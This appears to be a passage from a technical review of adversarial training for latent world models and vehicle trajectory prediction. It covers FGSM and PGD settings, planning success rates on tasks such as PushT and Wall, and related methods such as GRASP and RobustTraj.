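In the algorithm as printed, only the first time step starts from a random perturbation. Each later time step starts from the perturbation the attack found at the previous one. If a coordinate is at the upper edge and its gradient then turns negative, a step of 1.25 radii moves it only to −0.25 radii. The attack is therefore weaker at later time steps wherever the gradient's sign keeps changing.

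### One update in numbers

In a simple example, the latent state has one feature, the action has one coordinate, and a batch contains two trajectories. The state's standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.5, and the action's are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. Multiplying these averages by scaling factors of 0.20 and 0.08 gives radii of 0.1 for the state and 0.024 for the action. The step sizes are 1.25 times the radii, or 0.125 and 0.03.

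Suppose the current model is *f*(*z*, *a*) = 0.9*z* + 0.5*a*, and one record has *z* = 1.0, *a* = 0.2 and a next state of 0.98. The model predicts 1.0, which is 0.02 too high. Let the random start be −0.04 for the state and +0.01 for the action. The prediction is then 0.969, which is too low, so both gradients are negative and the attack decreases both perturbations. The step would take the state perturbation to −0.165, but clipping returns it to −0.1. The action perturbation reaches −0.02, which is within its range.

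| Stage | State | Action | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded input | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.0004 |
| Random start | 0.960 | 0.210 | 0.969 | 0.0001 |
| After the step and clipping | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.900 | 0.0064 |
| True worst case | 1.100 | 0.224 | 1.102 | 0.0149 |

The worst case lies in the opposite direction, and FGSM without a random start would have found it here. The random start can make FGSM miss the worst case when a model is linear and has a nonzero residual.

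The parameter update uses the input (0.9, 0.18) and the target 0.98. With a learning rate of 0.1, chosen to make the effect visible, the weights change from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.914 and 0.503. The error at the perturbed input falls from 0.080 to 0.067, but the error at the recorded input rises from 0.020 to 0.035. About six in ten random starts perturb the input upwards instead. The resulting updates lower both weights by more than this one raises them, so updates on this record still shrink the weights on average, as in linear regression.

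### Why the attack starts at a random point

The random start, the step of 1.25 radii and the clipping come from *Fast is better than free* by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020). They trained classifiers on CIFAR10 with a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
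|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1 radius | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1.25 radii | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 2 radii | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

Starting from an earlier perturbation worked almost as well as a random start, so carrying perturbations from one time step to the next, as Agrawal and colleagues do, probably does little harm. They also cite Wong and colleagues' conclusion that this form of FGSM matches PGD. It matches the 45.8% that Wong and colleagues list for the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, but PGD training with the same modern speed-ups reached 50.7%, almost five points more than the best FGSM result.

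The two results of 0.0% come from a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the points that FGSM produces but loses all resistance to other perturbations. In an experiment in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), this happened around the 23rd pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD fell abruptly from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% and the training loss looked very good.

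Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit of a random start in FGSM training to shorter perturbations on average. With a step of 1.25 radii, a coordinate reaches the edge of the allowed box in five of eight cases and otherwise stops between a quarter of the radius and the full radius. Their formula gives a root mean square change of 0.89 radii. FGSM with no randomness and a step shortened to 7/255 was almost exactly as robust as the version with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%, both with training stopped before any collapse). Wong and colleagues had attributed the benefit to variety, since plain FGSM produces only corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disproved this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training, which gave 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

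A shorter perturbation helps because FGSM relies on the gradient staying roughly constant within the box. With a random start, training still worked at a radius of 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

The random start also helps FGSM in regression when the model fits a record perfectly. The gradient at that record is zero, so FGSM would otherwise have no direction to step in. Shrinking the step, as in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, would not solve this problem.

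### A third radius, and the settings for each task

DINO-WM also receives proprioceptive readings, which describe the position of the robot's own body, and stores the features computed from them in a separate part of the latent state. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scale of these features was incompatible with that of the visual features, so they gave them their own radius. If the visual features had a standard deviation of 2 and the body-position features one of 0.1, a shared radius of 0.4 would be 0.2 standard deviations for the visual features and 4 for the body-position features. For simplicity, they set the value for body position equal to the value for actions in every experiment.

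| Task | Recorded trajectories | Passes through the data | Visual | Body position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT: push a T-shaped block into place | 18,500 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PointMaze: steer a ball through a maze | 2,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Wall: reach the next room through a door | 1,920 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Reacher: move a two-joint arm to a target | 10,000 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
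| Rope: push a rope into a given position | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Granular: push about 100 particles into place | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The values for the two navigation tasks are four times as large as those for the other tasks. In both groups, the value for body position and actions is 40% of the visual value.

The paper labels the last three columns ε, the symbol for a radius, but the numbers look like scaling factors. The algorithm takes scaling factors as input, and radii based on standard deviations from four different tasks would be unlikely to be the same round numbers. The instructions with Agrawal and colleagues' code include the training commands but none of these values, so it is unclear which reading is correct.

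Whether 0.20 is a scaling factor or a radius matters to anyone who wants to reuse the settings. If it is a scaling factor, the perturbation of the visual features is a little under a fifth as long as the latent state's typical distance from its average along the trajectory. This ratio holds for any number of features because both lengths grow with the square root of that number. If 0.20 is a radius, the perturbation's strength depends on the scale of the features, so the same radius could be mild for one encoder and severe for another.

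### How much the scaling factors matter

Agrawal and colleagues tested the scaling factors for the state and the action on Wall, trying all 36 combinations of the values 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. For each combination, they either computed the radii once from the first batch and kept them fixed, or recomputed them for every batch as in the algorithm above. They measured how often a gradient-based planner reached the goal when it could replan along the way.

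Recomputing the radii made no consistent difference compared with keeping them fixed. This is plausible for the latent states because a frozen encoder always gives the same features for the same image, so later batches differ from the first only in which trajectories they contain.

The paper is inconsistent about which scaling factors are safe. In the text, Agrawal and colleagues call the method robust for state factors up to 0.5 and action factors up to 1, but in the caption of the results figure they give an upper limit of 0.2 for both. In the appendix, they report no consistent degradation for state factors up to 0.5, then say in the next sentence that 0.5 can significantly reduce success. A state factor of 0.2 is within every stated range, but 0.5 is doubtful.

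All these ranges start at zero, and with both factors at zero the method reduces to further ordinary training on the same data. If success is really stable from zero upwards, such training should do about as well on Wall as training with an adversary. The test may be too easy to reveal a difference, since models with the chosen settings succeed on well over 90% of the Wall problems when they can replan. A comparison with unperturbed fine-tuning, without replanning, would separate the effect of the adversary from that of extra training.

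Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the failures at large state factors occur because the perturbation distorts what the features represent. Catastrophic overfitting is another possible cause, because one-step training also fails at large radii in image classification. If the features lose their meaning, only a smaller radius helps, but if the one-step attack causes the failures, PGD training might work at the same radius. Wong and colleagues detect catastrophic overfitting by running a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch, and a similar check of the next-state error would take little compute here.

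### One attack step or several

Agrawal and colleagues used FGSM mainly to save computation, and they compared it with two- and three-step PGD. The first version of their paper gives success rates both for executing a single plan from start to finish and for replanning. The comparison in the revised version keeps only the replanning results.

| Training attack | PointMaze, minutes per pass | PointMaze, single plan | PointMaze, replanning | Wall, minutes per pass | Wall, single plan | Wall, replanning |
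|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 120 | 70% | 94% | 14 | 34% | 94% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 165 | 80% | 96% | 20 | 8% | 90% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 201 | 78% | 94% | 24 | 14% | 94% |

Three-step PGD needs twice as many backward passes as FGSM, but training takes only about 70% longer, presumably because part of the work, such as loading and encoding the images, doesn't depend on the attack. With replanning, the longer training brings no measurable improvement. The rates range from 90% to 96%, a difference of three problems if each rate comes from 50 test problems, as in the main results of the revised paper.

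When the planner plans only once, the differences are larger and go in opposite directions on PointMaze and Wall. On PointMaze, the models trained with PGD solved about five more problems out of 50 than the FGSM model, which could be chance. On Wall, the FGSM model solved 17 and the two-step PGD model only 4. The choice of test problems alone is unlikely to explain that gap, although two training runs with the same attack might also differ. Replanning reduces the gap because the planner receives the real state after each action it executes and can correct its course.

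A stronger attack in training therefore doesn't reliably give a better model for planning. This may be because a stronger attack with a fixed target also suppresses more of the model's real response to actions, and a planner needs that response to get through a narrow door.

However, the comparison between FGSM and PGD may not isolate the effect of the number of steps. Agrawal and colleagues' printed PGD formula multiplies the step size by the gradient itself, whereas Wong and colleagues use only the gradient's sign. If the experiments followed the printed formula, PGD would have barely moved the records that the model already fitted well from their starting points, because their gradients are small. PGD with two or three steps could then have been a weaker attack than FGSM on those records.

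## Planning results with adversarially trained world models

Gradient-based planners reached their goals more often after Adversarial World Modeling. When the planner could replan, success rose from 76% to 92% on PushT and from 42% to 76% on Reacher. Planning success depends both on how accurate a model's predictions are and on how easily a planner can search them, so these gains do not by themselves show that the predictions became more accurate.

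### How the tests work

Agrawal and colleagues used 50 test problems per task. On PushT, PointMaze and Wall, the start and the goal are 25 time steps apart, so a plan consists of five blocks of five actions. The planner starts from random actions and adjusts them to bring the predicted features closer to those of the goal image. Intermediate states also count towards this distance, each with half the weight of the one before on PushT and double on the two navigation tasks. The researchers chose these weights because they improved planning.

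The gradient-based planner uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. In the single-plan test, the planner takes 300 gradient steps and then executes the whole plan. In the replanning test, it makes up to ten plans of 100 gradient steps each, starting each plan from the state the simulator has actually reached. The table gives success rates, in percent, from the first version of the paper.

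| Planner and world model | PushT, single plan | PushT, replanning | PointMaze, single plan | PointMaze, replanning | Wall, single plan | Wall, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original | 54 | 76 | 24 | 68 | 10 | 80 |
| Gradient, Online World Modeling | 52 | 76 | 14 | 88 | 18 | 80 |
| Gradient, adversarial | 82 | 92 | 70 | 94 | 34 | 94 |
| CEM, original | 78 | 92 | 90 | 90 | 32 | 82 |
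| CEM, Online World Modeling | 90 | 92 | 62 | 96 | 54 | 90 |
| CEM, adversarial | 94 | 92 | 88 | 98 | 30 | 94 |

Adversarial training raised the success rate of the gradient-based planner in all six columns. With replanning, the planner matched CEM using the original model on PushT, and solved two more problems than CEM did on PointMaze and six more on Wall.

The size of the gain depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent and replanning, success rose only from 56% to 66% on PushT, from 42% to 50% on PointMaze and from 12% to 14% on Wall. Adversarial training therefore did not make the models easy to search with every gradient method.

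For the two tasks in which a robot arm moves a rope or a pile of particles, the first version reports the Chamfer distance instead of a success rate. This distance measures how far the points of the final arrangement are from the nearest points of the goal arrangement, so lower is better. With gradient-based planning, adversarial training reduced it from 1.73 to 0.93 on Rope and from 0.30 to 0.24 on Granular. CEM with the original model already reached 0.93 on Rope and 0.22 on Granular.

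### What 50 problems can resolve

On PushT, the rise from 76% to 92% is a difference of eight problems. If the two models faced independent samples of 50 problems, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{50}} \approx 0.072 ,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 30 percentage points. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. For Reacher, the interval runs from 16 to 52 points. The 12-point lead over CEM on Wall has an interval from just below zero to 25, so the data support the conclusion that gradient-based planning caught up with CEM better than the conclusion that it overtook it.

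If both models faced the same 50 problems, the precision of the comparison depends on how many problems only one of them solved. A net gain of eight could come from eight problems gained and none lost, an imbalance that two equally good models would produce less than 1% of the time. It could also come from twelve gained and four lost, which they would produce about 8% of the time.

The revised paper adds a spread computed from three batches of 16 problems. This spread reflects some of the variation between problems, but not how much retraining the model would change the result.

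Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied these sources of error on LeWorldModel, a latent world model that trains its encoder and predictor together. They estimate that a 50-problem test can't detect effects smaller than 4 to 7 points. The success rates of their unmodified models varied by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, more than any effect they produced by further training. Most of the single-plan gains in the table are larger than 26 points, but none of the replanning gains on the three tasks is.

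### Planning time and other models

Gradient-based planning with the adversarially trained models took about a tenth as long as CEM. The CEM settings released with DINO-WM evaluate 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 predicted trajectories per plan. The gradient-based planner evaluates one trajectory per step, or 300 per plan, each with a backward pass. It is just as fast on the original model, but adversarial training makes it successful enough to replace CEM.

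Agrawal and colleagues also tested IRIS, a world model that learns its own encoder and represents images as sequences of discrete symbols. After adversarial training, its success rate on Wall rose from 0% to 8% with gradient-based planning and from 4% to 6% with CEM. If these rates also come from 50 problems, IRIS solved four more problems with gradient-based planning and one more with CEM. These changes are in the same direction as the DINO-WM results, but IRIS still failed on more than 90% of the problems with either planner.

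The revised paper adds tests on LeWorldModel, where planning also improved. It also adds tests of planning human body poses with Nymeria, a dataset of people recorded by wearable cameras and motion sensors.

With goals 50 time steps away, the adversarially trained model solved 26% of the PushT problems, compared with 16% for the original model. On PointMaze, it solved 88%, compared with 70%. The PushT difference is only five problems, and the planner still failed on most PushT problems.

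### Online World Modeling

The same paper proposes a second method, Online World Modeling, which trains the model on the planner's own mistakes. It repeats these steps:

1. Take the first and last states of a recorded trajectory as start and goal.
2. Find a plan between them by gradient descent through the current model.
3. Execute the planned actions in the simulator and encode the images that result.
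4. Add these states and actions to a new dataset and train the model on it with the ordinary next-state loss.

Online World Modeling uses the true consequences of the planned actions as targets, so it does not need a fixed target. It resembles DAgger, a method for training robot controllers in which an expert labels the situations that the controller itself runs into, except that the simulator provides the labels.

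Simulators are often slow, and there may be no simulator for a real robot. On the three tasks, simulating 25 time steps took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds, while the world model took 0.03 seconds for the same steps.

With Adam, Online World Modeling clearly improved the success rate only on PointMaze with replanning, from 68% to 88%. Success with replanning did not change on PushT or Wall. With CEM and a single plan on PointMaze, the success rate fell from 90% to 62%, or 14 fewer problems solved. The new dataset contains only trajectories from the gradient-based planner, so the model may have become less accurate on the kinds of actions that CEM samples.

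### Smoother gradients or wider coverage

Gradient-based planning can fail because the planner reaches states that the training data do not cover, or because the predicted distance to the goal has too many bumps and flat regions for gradient descent. Online World Modeling addresses the first problem by training on new data from the states that the planner visits. Adversarial training only perturbs recorded states and actions, without running the planner. It still worked better than Online World Modeling on all three tasks when planning used Adam, so Agrawal and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to smoother gradients.

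They support this with a plot for PushT, which shows the predicted distance to the goal on a plane through three action sequences: the recorded one and the plans found with the original and the adversarially trained model. After adversarial training, the predicted distance varied more smoothly and had a wider basin around the minimum. However, the plot covers only two directions in a 50-dimensional space, since a plan consists of 25 two-dimensional actions.

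An experiment by Cheung and He also provides evidence against coverage as the main problem, at least for CEM. They divided the PushT workspace into cells and counted how often the block appears in each. The unmodified model solved 80% of the problems that start in rarely visited cells and all of those that start in the most visited cells. They then trained the model on a selection of the data that raised the share of rare positions from 27% to 44%. Success on the rare starts changed by only 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 6.0. This reweighting repeats existing data, though, and new trajectories in those regions might have helped more.

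Other results don't fit an explanation based on gradients alone. On Wall, plain gradient descent with replanning had a success rate of 38% with Online World Modeling and 14% with adversarial training. On PushT, adversarial training raised the single-plan success rate of CEM, which uses no gradients, from 78% to 94%. Part of that gain may come from a low baseline, because Tian and colleagues measured 92% for CEM with the original model.

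The comparison is also uneven in training data. Adversarial training used every recorded trajectory, while Online World Modeling used 6,000 on PushT and 500 on PointMaze, about a third and a quarter of the total. Both methods used all the trajectories only on Wall. More planner trajectories might have improved the results on PushT and PointMaze.

### What happened to the prediction error

Agrawal and colleagues do not report the clean error of the trained models or their error under attack. They report a difference between two clean errors. At each step, the one-step error compares the model's prediction with the encoded image from the simulator:

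$$\Delta_t = \big\| f_\theta(\Phi(s_t), a_t) - \Phi(h(s_t, a_t)) \big\|^2 .$$

Here Φ is the encoder and *h* is the simulator. They average this error over recorded action sequences and over sequences from the gradient-based planner, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference was negative for the original model on PushT, so it predicted the results of planned actions less accurately than those of recorded ones. After adversarial training, the difference was positive on all three tasks.

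The difference can become positive even when both errors rise. Suppose a model has an error of 1.0 on recorded actions and 1.5 on planned ones, a difference of −0.5. If training raises these errors to 2.0 and 1.6, the difference becomes +0.4. Adversarial training with a fixed target could well raise the error on recorded actions, as it did in linear regression and usually did in image denoising. How much clean accuracy these world models lost is therefore unknown.

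A small loss of accuracy might not matter for planning. Cheung and He trained LeWorldModel for five more passes through the PushT data and measured the one-step error in physical units, using a network that estimates positions and angles from the predicted features. The first pass reduced the error by 32% and raised CEM's success rate by 4.4 points. The next four reduced the error by another 11%, but the success rate stayed level. Across the 15 models saved after the first pass or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. On TwoRoom, another navigation task with a door, a 93% reduction in error left the success rate practically unchanged.

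These experiments suggest that one-step error predicts planning success poorly. However, they only lowered the error, so they don't establish how much a model's error can rise before planning success falls.

### How much plain further training achieves

Some of the gain from Adversarial World Modeling could come from the extra training itself. Agrawal and colleagues found stable success on Wall for scaling factors that include zero, which means training without an adversary. If taken literally, this result implies that two further passes of ordinary training would account for most of the rise from 80% to 94% on that task.

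The evidence from other experiments is mixed:

- Online World Modeling is also further training without an adversary, and with Adam and replanning it left success on Wall at 80% and on PushT at 76%. Its training data differ from the recorded trajectories, so it is not an exact control.
- Tian and colleagues trained the DINO-WM model for Wall further on its original data. CEM then solved 42% of 50 problems with a single plan, compared with 39% of 148 problems before.
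- For CEM on LeWorldModel, five more passes of ordinary training raised success on PushT by 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 8.9. Cheung and He had originally proposed an additional training objective, and it turned out to be no better than this control.
- *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) proposes to make gradient-based planning easier by straightening the paths that features follow over time. Training an encoder or an added layer improved planning even without the term in the loss that enforces straightness.

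The gains on PushT and PointMaze, especially the rise from 24% to 70% with a single plan on PointMaze, are much larger than any effect of plain training in the first three experiments, so the adversary probably contributed to them. For the replanning result on Wall, the existing evidence does not separate the effect of the adversary from that of plain training.

### Where CEM did not benefit

On Granular, adversarial training made CEM worse, raising the Chamfer distance from 0.22 to 0.28, and CEM with the original model was the best combination. On Rope, adversarial training improved CEM, lowering the distance from 0.93 to 0.82. The first version reports no uncertainty for these distances, so the increase on Granular may be chance, but it suggests that a model trained for gradient-based planning may not suit every planner.

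On Wall, adversarial training barely changed single-plan success with CEM. The success rate was 30% with adversarial training, and 32% when Agrawal and colleagues repeated the DINO-WM paper's test. The original results table shows a larger drop because it compares the 30% with the 74% reported in the DINO-WM paper. Tian and colleagues found 39% on the same task with the released model and planner, which is compatible with 32% on 50 problems.

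They also traced the low success on Wall to an error in the data. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. A model trained on both predicts only half the distance that an action moves the agent. After they corrected the positions and trained the model further, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82%.

This error may explain why Online World Modeling raised CEM's single-plan success rate on Wall from 32% to 54% while adversarial training did not raise it. New trajectories from the simulator can supply correct positions, whereas adversarial training with a fixed target keeps the recorded next state, including any error in it.

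### Plans that exploit the model

On Wall, CEM's success peaked after 11 rounds of search and then fell. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. To measure how often a search ends in such a plan, they execute the current plan after every round. Among problems solved in at least one round, the adversarial rate is the share that the final plan fails to solve. For CEM on Wall, this is 64 of 122, or 52%.

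CEM selects the candidate plans with the shortest predicted distance to the goal. That distance can be short because the plan is good or because the model underestimates it. In early rounds, the predicted differences between plans were mostly real. In round 10, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two plans also appeared in the simulator. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so CEM was selecting largely for model errors.

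The model's predictions barely help to identify failing plans. Tian and colleagues tested whether various measures could separate the plans that still succeeded from those that had stopped working. A measure that ranks every failing plan above every successful one scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On Wall, the predicted cost scored 0.51, and the distance of the predicted final state from the training data scored 0.47. The planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look like the goal, whether or not they work.

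The problem was common in only some of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and six had rates of 8% or less. The rate was zero for CEM with DINO-WM on PushT and PointMaze. This fits the tests of Agrawal and colleagues, in which CEM solved 90% of the PointMaze problems with a single plan, but CEM is not as reliable on Wall.

### Reading the actions back

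Tian and colleagues add a round-trip check to repair the planner without retraining the world model. A small network *g* learns from recorded data to infer the action that leads from one latent state to the next. The planner predicts the states a candidate plan would produce, *g* infers the actions from those states, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the planned actions.

The models predict one state per block of five actions. In a navigation task, pushes of 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and pushes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 lead to nearly the same place, so two consecutive states reveal only the sum of the actions between them. The check therefore compares sums. For a plan with *H* blocks, the mismatch is

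$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - \mathrm{sum}(a_t) \big\|^2 ,$$

and the planner minimises the predicted cost plus λ*r*(*a*). The weight λ adjusts to the spread of costs and mismatches among the current candidates.

Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a mismatch of 0.9, and a working plan has a cost of 0.15 and a mismatch of 0.1. If the mismatch is weighted by λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.19 and 0.16, so the planner selects the working plan. The mismatch term can correct this ranking without identifying every bad plan, as long as the weighted difference in mismatch (0.08) exceeds the difference in predicted cost (0.05).

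The table gives single-plan success rates for some of the tested combinations. JEPA-WM is another latent world model, and MPPI is a planner that, like CEM, samples many action sequences. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for its average plan, while the success rates are for a sampled plan.

| World model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
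| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped most on tasks where many searches ended in adversarial plans and brought no significant gain where few did. Reacher is an exception, since many of its searches ended in adversarial plans but the gain was small. The effects of its joint torques don't simply add up as those of pushes do, so a check that compares sums tests less of the plan.

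On Wall, stopping CEM at its best round gave 56% and penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 61%, compared with 76% for the check. The check required 4.5 minutes to train the small network and 0.2% more planning time.

Most of this advantage disappears on Wall when the agent can replan. The released replanning procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, and CEM's success rate was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%. A planner can therefore have a high success rate with replanning even if its individual plans often fail, so the replanning results for adversarial training are also limited evidence of how good the individual plans are.

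Neither paper combines the two approaches. On Wall, the check nearly doubled CEM's single-plan success, while adversarial training did not improve it. However, the check was not tested with gradient-based planning, where adversarial training had its largest effects.

### Blocking gradients through the states

A planner can also avoid the unreliable gradients instead of smoothing them. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, a planner that works with an unmodified world model. An ordinary gradient-based planner computes each predicted state from the previous one and sends gradients back through the whole chain. GRASP treats the intermediate states as separate variables and adjusts them together with the actions, so it can evaluate all steps in parallel.

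Changing states freely allows adversarial perturbations. Psenka and colleagues started from states far from the goal and set the action to zero. A small step along the gradient with respect to the state made the model predict the goal as the next state. Adversarial World Modeling trains against perturbations of the same kind, small changes to the latent state that cause large prediction errors.

GRASP blocks the gradient through the state input and keeps the one through the action. With *g* now standing for the goal state, its loss is

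$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( \| \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \|_2^2 + \gamma \, \| \hat s_{t+1} - g \|_2^2 \Big), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = F(\bar s_t, a_t) .$$

The hat marks the model's prediction, and the bar marks a state that the gradient computation treats as a constant. The first term makes consecutive states agree with the model's predictions. Because no gradient flows through the barred states, this term alone would pull the states towards whatever the current actions produce, regardless of the goal. The second term therefore pulls every prediction towards the goal. Random noise on the states helps the planner escape poor solutions, such as a straight path through a wall.

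On PushT with 40 time steps, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of 500 trials with the state gradient blocked and in 46.6% with it left in, a difference of about four standard errors. But the planner still needs some state gradients. After every 100 updates it runs a short phase of ordinary gradient descent through the full chain, and without these phases its success rate was 1.6%. Psenka and colleagues proved that if a loss doesn't use the state gradient, its minima can't all be physically consistent plans.

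| Time steps to the goal, PushT | CEM | Ordinary gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

GRASP's advantage appears at long horizons. At 40 steps, it was about as successful as CEM but took a median of 8.5 seconds per successful plan, compared with CEM's 35.3. At 30 steps or fewer, CEM was at least as successful on all three tasks.

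These rates are hard to compare with those of Agrawal and colleagues. On Wall, ordinary gradient descent with a single plan succeeded over 90% of the time in the GRASP tests, but only 10% of the time when Agrawal and colleagues ran it with Adam. One reason may be that Psenka and colleagues searched for the best settings for each task and horizon. They also state that their metrics measure success under the learned world model. If this means they scored predicted outcomes rather than simulated ones, a plan that exploits the model's errors would count as a success.

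Psenka and colleagues say they block gradients to remedy badly behaved latent states, and that adversarial training is one way to make such remedies unnecessary.

### Attacks on the camera image

None of these planning tests includes an outside attacker. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may also protect a world model against disturbances in its environment, but they don't test this. ARB4WM, the attack benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, shows how vulnerable world models without such training can be. Its four controllers belong to the Dreamer family, in which the world model generates imagined experience to train the network that chooses the actions.

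The benchmark's robustness score averages performance over a range of perturbation radii, on a scale where 1 is full performance throughout. The most robust controller, R2-Dreamer, scored as follows:

| Perturbation of the image | Robot-arm tasks | Movement and balance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Attack on the predicted dynamics | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Attack on the estimated value of the state | 0.50 | 0.35 |
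| Attack that makes the choice of action more random | 0.47 | 0.38 |

As in image classification, resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an optimised attack. The attack on the predicted dynamics was the most damaging in only four of the 80 pairs of controller and task, while the attack on the estimated value was the most damaging in 32. Training only the dynamics model against perturbations would therefore leave other parts of such a controller vulnerable.

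The timing of an attack also matters, because these controllers carry a memory of past images and early errors stay in it after the attack stops. On four of the movement and balance tasks, attacking R2-Dreamer only in the first half of an episode gave an average score of 0.75, and attacking only in the second half gave 0.81. When the attack altered only every fourth image, the score was 0.94, so three clean images between altered ones were enough for the controller to recover.

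Adversarial World Modeling trains its predictor against perturbations of the encoder's output features and keeps the encoder frozen. A small change to the pixels can move these features by more than the training radius, and the adversarial training does not cover changes that large.

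## Vehicle trajectory prediction: perturbations in metres and in control actions

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds so that its planner can keep clear of them. A trajectory prediction model makes this forecast from their recent positions and usually a map. These positions are in metres, so a perturbation radius has a physical meaning that it lacks for the feature vectors of a latent world model.

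The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted positions *ŷ* and the actual positions *y* over *T* future time steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \| \hat y_t - y_t \|_2 .$$

After the same past motion, a vehicle can turn or drive straight on, so most models output several possible paths. Many studies score only the best of them.

### An attacker who drives slightly off course

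Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave an early full treatment of adversarial training for trajectory prediction in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, and called their method RobustTraj. They used nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city drives with a position every half second. The models predict six seconds of motion from the previous two and are scored on the best of five predicted paths.

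The attacker is another driver, who knows the model's parameters and alters the path of their own car. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate of each past position may shift by up to the perturbation radius. The recorded future path is still treated as the correct prediction.

Cao and colleagues used radii of 0.5 and 1.0 metres. They take one metre as the furthest a standard car can deviate without entering another lane. The true limit depends on the road. A car 1.7 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. But on local roads in the United States, 0.3 metres can be enough to enter the next lane, as Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*.

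Small shifts in position matter because they change the car's apparent speed. If an attacker moves the second-to-last position back by 0.5 metres and the last one forward by 0.5 metres, the car appears to be moving 2 m/s faster than it is. A model that extrapolated at this speed would be off by 7 metres on average over the next six seconds. AgentFormer, the most accurate of the three models tested, had an error of 1.86 metres without an attack and 5.09 metres when the attack could shift positions by up to 0.5 metres.

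### Why plain adversarial training did poorly

Plain adversarial training at a radius of 0.5 lowered AgentFormer's error under attack only to 3.81 and raised its clean error to 2.52. Cao and colleagues attribute this poor result to the random numbers, called a latent code, that AgentFormer draws to produce each of its different predicted paths. The gradient that guides the attack depends on these random numbers, so the resulting perturbations are too weak to train on.

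Training was also unstable. The attack changes whenever the model changes, and the model's encoder can turn a small shift in position into a large change in features. If these features become too noisy, the model may learn to ignore the past path and predict how cars generally move.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated this failure on images of handwritten digits. They trained a model of the same type to complete a digit from its top left quarter. After training with adversarial noise, the model drew a digit determined by its latent code, regardless of the quarter it received.

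### The parts of RobustTraj

RobustTraj computes the attack with the mean latent code instead of a random one, which gives PGD a consistent gradient. Cao and colleagues call this the deterministic attack. With the resulting perturbation δ, training minimises

$$L(X+\delta,\, Y) + L(X,\, Y) + \beta \, \| f(X+\delta) - f(X) \|_2 ,$$

where *X* is the past, *Y* the recorded future, *L* the model's ordinary training loss and *f* the encoder. The second term is the loss on clean data. Adding it gives equal weight to clean and perturbed inputs, much like the weighted sum that Javanmard and colleagues used to trace the trade-off in linear regression. The last term stops the encoder from amplifying the perturbation. Its weight β is 0.1.

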